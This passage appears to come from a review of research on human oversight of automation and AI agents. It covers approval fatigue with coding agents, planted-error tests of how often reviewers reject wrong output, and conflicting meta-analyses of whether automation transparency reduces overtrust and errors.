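Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to doubt the analogy. They also say that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and cite users' accounts of fading attention and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The experiment is much less relevant, because writing an essay with help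 is a different task from checking an agent. The interviews with developers that Mitchell and colleagues also cite are not fully independent support, because Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

People can also adapt by trusting a system too much. A driver whose car handles a thousand miles without incident learns that looking away is usually safe, and the NTSB suggests that this kind of familiarity leads drivers to disengage. Adaptation works best when mistakes are frequent and quickly visible, like a coding agent's failed tests, and less well when they stay hidden, like a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

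Developers may catch more harmful requests if an agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a week and one is harmful. If fixed rules can safely approve 180 routine requests, such as reading a file, the developer reviews only 20. The developer then has more time for each, and one in 20 is harmful instead of one in 200. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits of this sort, along with breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. Reducing the number of requests doesn't help if the rules approve the harmful one.

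Usage logs alone can't settle the dispute. If experienced users approve more actions automatically, they may have learned which ones are safe or may have stopped paying attention. More frequent interruptions could mean that users are supervising more closely or that the agent is performing worse. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, though reviews could also get shorter because users are becoming more skilled.

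Their proposal to plant known errors in an agent's output is more promising, because it would measure the correct rejection rate in ordinary work. A developer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has an observed rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so a company would have to pool results from many people. It would also have to follow the same developers over time, because a difference between veterans and newcomers could reflect who keeps using agents rather than a change in how well people supervise them.

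## Reviews and meta-analyses

Most experiments on transparency are too small to be conclusive on their own, so researchers have tried to combine them. A *narrative review* summarises results in words or counts how many studies support each conclusion. A *meta-analysis* converts each result to a common scale and averages them. Four attempts to combine the evidence reached conclusions ranging from a large benefit to no demonstrable benefit.

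### Four verdicts on transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and the first days of 2021. An experiment qualified if it concerned safety-critical work, compared at least two degrees of transparency, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,714 search results, 17 experiments qualified, the oldest from 2014. Eight used the SAT model to design their displays. Twelve tested non-experts, mostly students and local volunteers. Four tested "expert" participants, who were car drivers in two of the experiments.

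Too many papers gave incomplete statistics for the results to be averaged, so the reviewers marked each result as an improvement, a decline or no effect. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve with transparency, and only two experiments found a higher workload. The benefits were clearest when people responded to an adviser's proposals or supervised a system and sometimes took over, but were unclear in the six experiments where people only monitored the automation.

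A smaller review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) covered five experiments. As van de Merwe and colleagues summarise it, people tended to use automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but adding still more information did not consistently help.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) reach the most favourable conclusion in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Short (2026) reports their average effects in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. Transparency raised trust by 0.81 standard deviations and dependence on the automation by 0.45, and lowered error rates by 0.99. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.99 means the average person with transparency makes fewer errors than about 84% of people without it.

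In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle." An example analysis in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

| Review | Experiments | Which ones counted | Method | Verdict on performance |
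|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft | 5 | Tests of displays with different amounts of transparency | Summary in words | Some benefit, but more information is not always better |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Peer-reviewed, safety-critical work | Count of directions | Generally favourable |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Many forms of transparency | Average effect | Large fall in errors |
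| Rajabiyazdi | 46, of which 10 in the example analysis | Randomised, with a defined difference in information | Average effect | No conclusion that it helps |

### Why the verdicts differ

The reviews disagree partly because they used different rules for including experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded technical reports, where the full results of the RoboLeader convoy experiments appeared, and do not describe the convoy among their tasks. Bhaskara's 2017 report included the convoy and therefore warned that too much information could make performance worse. Omitting one set of experiments can greatly affect a review of only 17.

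Those 17 are also not fully independent, because several came from the same research programmes and used the same simulated squad robot or similar base-defence missions. If transparency happens to help with one of these tasks, repeating the task adds favourable results without showing that transparency helps with others.

The reviews also define transparency differently. Short reports that Sargent and colleagues counted explanations of how a system works, statements of its confidence, and the raw data behind its predictions as transparency. Raw data can give an operator independent grounds for rejecting a recommendation, whereas an explanation may repeat the system's mistake, so a designer can't use an average across both to decide which to build.

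Rajabiyazdi tried to compare similar experiments by separating those that added one type of information from those that added two or more. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves fewer experiments in each group. Thirty of the 46 experiments measured task performance, and the example analysis used ten.

Ten studies may be too few to detect a benefit. Rajabiyazdi used a *random-effects* model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. If *k* studies are equally precise, the standard error of their average effect is:

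SE = √[(v + τ²) / k]

Here v is the variance due to chance within each study, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Suppose the average benefit is 0.3, v is 0.0625 and τ is 0.5. With ten studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.65, so a reviewer can't rule out zero benefit. With 81 studies and the same average, it runs from 0.18 to 0.42, and the reviewer reports a benefit.

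A designer, however, wants to know what effect transparency will have in the next system. The *prediction interval* gives a likely range for that effect by combining the spread of true effects with the uncertainty about their average. In this example, it runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 with either number of studies, so transparency would help on average but still do harm in a fair number of systems.

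But the number of studies probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. If the average benefit in Rajabiyazdi's ten studies had been 0.99, their true effects would have had to vary about three times as much as in the example for the interval to include zero. The benefits in those ten studies were more likely smaller than those in the broader collection.

Missing results could affect all of these reviews. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers had published favourable results and left the rest unpublished. Counting the direction of each study's result can also hide a real benefit. If transparency helps and each experiment has a 50% chance of detecting it, about half will be recorded as "no effect". Sargent and colleagues' large average is therefore reasonable evidence that additional information often improves performance, but poor evidence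 of how much a particular display would help.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The pooled results are a weak guide to overtrust mainly because "performance" usually combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice. The Australian vehicle experiments are an example. Tatasciore and colleagues describe their 2024 results as strong support for transparency, and overall accuracy did improve, but almost all of the gain came from accepting more right plans. A meta-analyst who recorded only accuracy would miss this and count the experiment as a success.

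Bhaskara's 2017 report does separate the two where the original papers allow it. Of the five studies it covers, only two provided usable rates for wrong advice: the convoy study and Mercado and colleagues' experiment on unmanned vehicles.

| | Basic plan | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
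| d′ | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

The figures for the basic plan were calculated from the gains that Bhaskara reports, and d′ and c from the percentages. These results are some of the best evidence that layered reporting can reduce overtrust. With statements of uncertainty, people accepted right plans about as often but rejected wrong ones 14 percentage points more often. Bhaskara suggests that the statements encouraged people to question the agent. However, the information behind the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong.

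Van de Merwe and colleagues also looked at whether people accepted right proposals and rejected wrong ones. People became better at both in three of the four relevant experiments, and the reviewers report that no experiment found a decline in decision accuracy. That is surprising, because their reference list includes the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which people with more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues, writing about the same literature, say that some research found less accurate use because people leaned towards agreeing with the automation. The accounts could be compatible if the effect depended on which levels of transparency the reviewers compared, but the arrows in the review's table don't show whether it did.

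The Australian group's own pooled analysis of six experiments is less encouraging, because fuller displays did not change how often participants accepted wrong plans. The experiments used closely related tasks, so the result is more precise than those of the broad reviews but applies to a narrower range of work.

Sargent and colleagues address the question more directly by separating routine tasks from recovery after the automation fails. The table gives the effects as Short reports them.

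| Effect of transparency | Routine tasks | Automation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

During failures, transparency reduced errors less than half as much as it did during routine work, and it increased dependence about four times as much. This looks like overtrust, although overtrust should have raised errors during failures rather than lowered them. The figures for dependence and errors may come from different experiments. "Dependence" also refers only to how often people used the automation, whether or not it was right. The rise in trust isn't reassuring either, since operators who learn that a system is failing should trust it less.

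Reduced checking by operators can mean either efficiency or complacency, so reviewers have to decide whether it is good or bad. Loft and colleagues count a drop in checking as a benefit of transparency because accuracy did not suffer. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the planner was more transparent. They also list fewer checks by nuclear operators among the signs of worse performance. Each judgment may be right for its task.

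Another problem is that the adviser's recommendation is usually present in every condition. *Deciphering automation transparency* points out that earlier experiments combined additional information with a recommendation, and that the recommendation may itself promote automation bias. The pooled results can't show whether people would do better with the information alone.

### The trade-off as automation does more

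A separate meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) concerns how much of the work a machine does. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. For example, a medical system might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it. The *degree of automation* rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

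Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). It also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29), a category that included following wrong advice. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls farther.

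The effect seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both by overlapping teams that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. That figure is a plausible reason to leave people some part in choosing actions, but it isn't a firm estimate.

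The analysis ranked conditions by statistical significance, so it doesn't show how large the losses were. Onnasch and colleagues also looked for signs that clearer displays reduced the trade-off and found none, but they were reluctant to conclude that clearer displays don't help because they had too few experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the trade-off is absent in complex work settings, citing their experiments on nuclear control rooms. The objection is reasonable, since most of the meta-analysis's participants were students. One of the nine experiments that measured both routine work and recovery also found that neither was related to the degree of automation. But the nuclear experiments were too small to show that the trade-off doesn't apply in a control room.

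Some researchers hope to escape the trade-off with *adaptive automation*, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and reported modest average gains of about 0.35 in task performance and 0.30 in safety measures. Johnson concludes that adaptation softens the trade-off, but the comparison groups included people working without automation as well as people using fixed automation. Part of the gain may therefore come from having automation at all.

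### Learned models, and whether the comparison is fair

Reviews of learned systems are less optimistic about explanations. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Conti, 2026) reviews 35 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, in fields such as cognitive psychology, human factors engineering and neuroscience. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Conti considers getting users to verify answers themselves more promising.

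This fits Fok and Weld's hypothesis that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model. The researchers had limited the model's size to make it easier to understand, and displayed its reasons as a graph of influences, a set of rules, or both. They found no evidence that showing the reasons improved reliance, trust, performance or workload, though a study this small could easily miss a benefit.

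Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled evidence on partly automated cars in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. This agrees with the on-road research that the NTSB reviewed. Their analysis concerns the effect of having automation rather than of explaining it, so it does not show whether a better display would keep drivers attentive.

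Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler reviewed research on human–AI collaboration from 2018 to 2024 to find the factors that affect performance. Their method, which they call a qualitative meta-analysis, doesn't produce a number to compare with Sargent and colleagues' 0.99.

On overall performance, then, the reviews of scripted aids mostly point towards a benefit and Conti's review points towards little or none. It would be wrong to attribute that difference to learning alone, because the two literatures differ in several other ways:

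- **Selection.** Conti looked for research on automation bias, which is where cases of people accepting wrong answers should be easiest to find. The other reviewers looked for research on transparency.
- **Tasks and participants.** Over half of van de Merwe and colleagues' experiments were military, and most used non-experts. Conti's review includes findings about professionals, some of whom may know enough to check an answer themselves.
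- **Accuracy of the report.** Experimenters can make a scripted adviser's reports accurate, but a learned model's may not be.
- **Outcomes.** Workload and situation awareness can improve without any change in how often people accept wrong advice.

Only the third difference is tied to learning, and even there the division isn't clean, since many experiments on "AI" explanations used scripted advice.

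Reliability is a problem for both literatures. Short describes four earlier experiments that varied both the reliability and the transparency of an adviser. The less reliable version was right 65% to 70% of the time, and the more reliable one 90% to 100%. Two of the experiments found that the effect of transparency depended on reliability, and the other two did not. Averages from such experiments may not apply to a system that makes one error in a thousand decisions, whether its designers wrote the rules or trained a model.

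A fairer comparison would give the same operators a scripted and a learned adviser for the same task, with equal error rates and similar displays. Researchers would record separately how often operators accepted right and wrong advice. They would also need to vary the accuracy of the learned adviser's reasons, to find out whether any loss came from the reasons themselves or from how operators read them.
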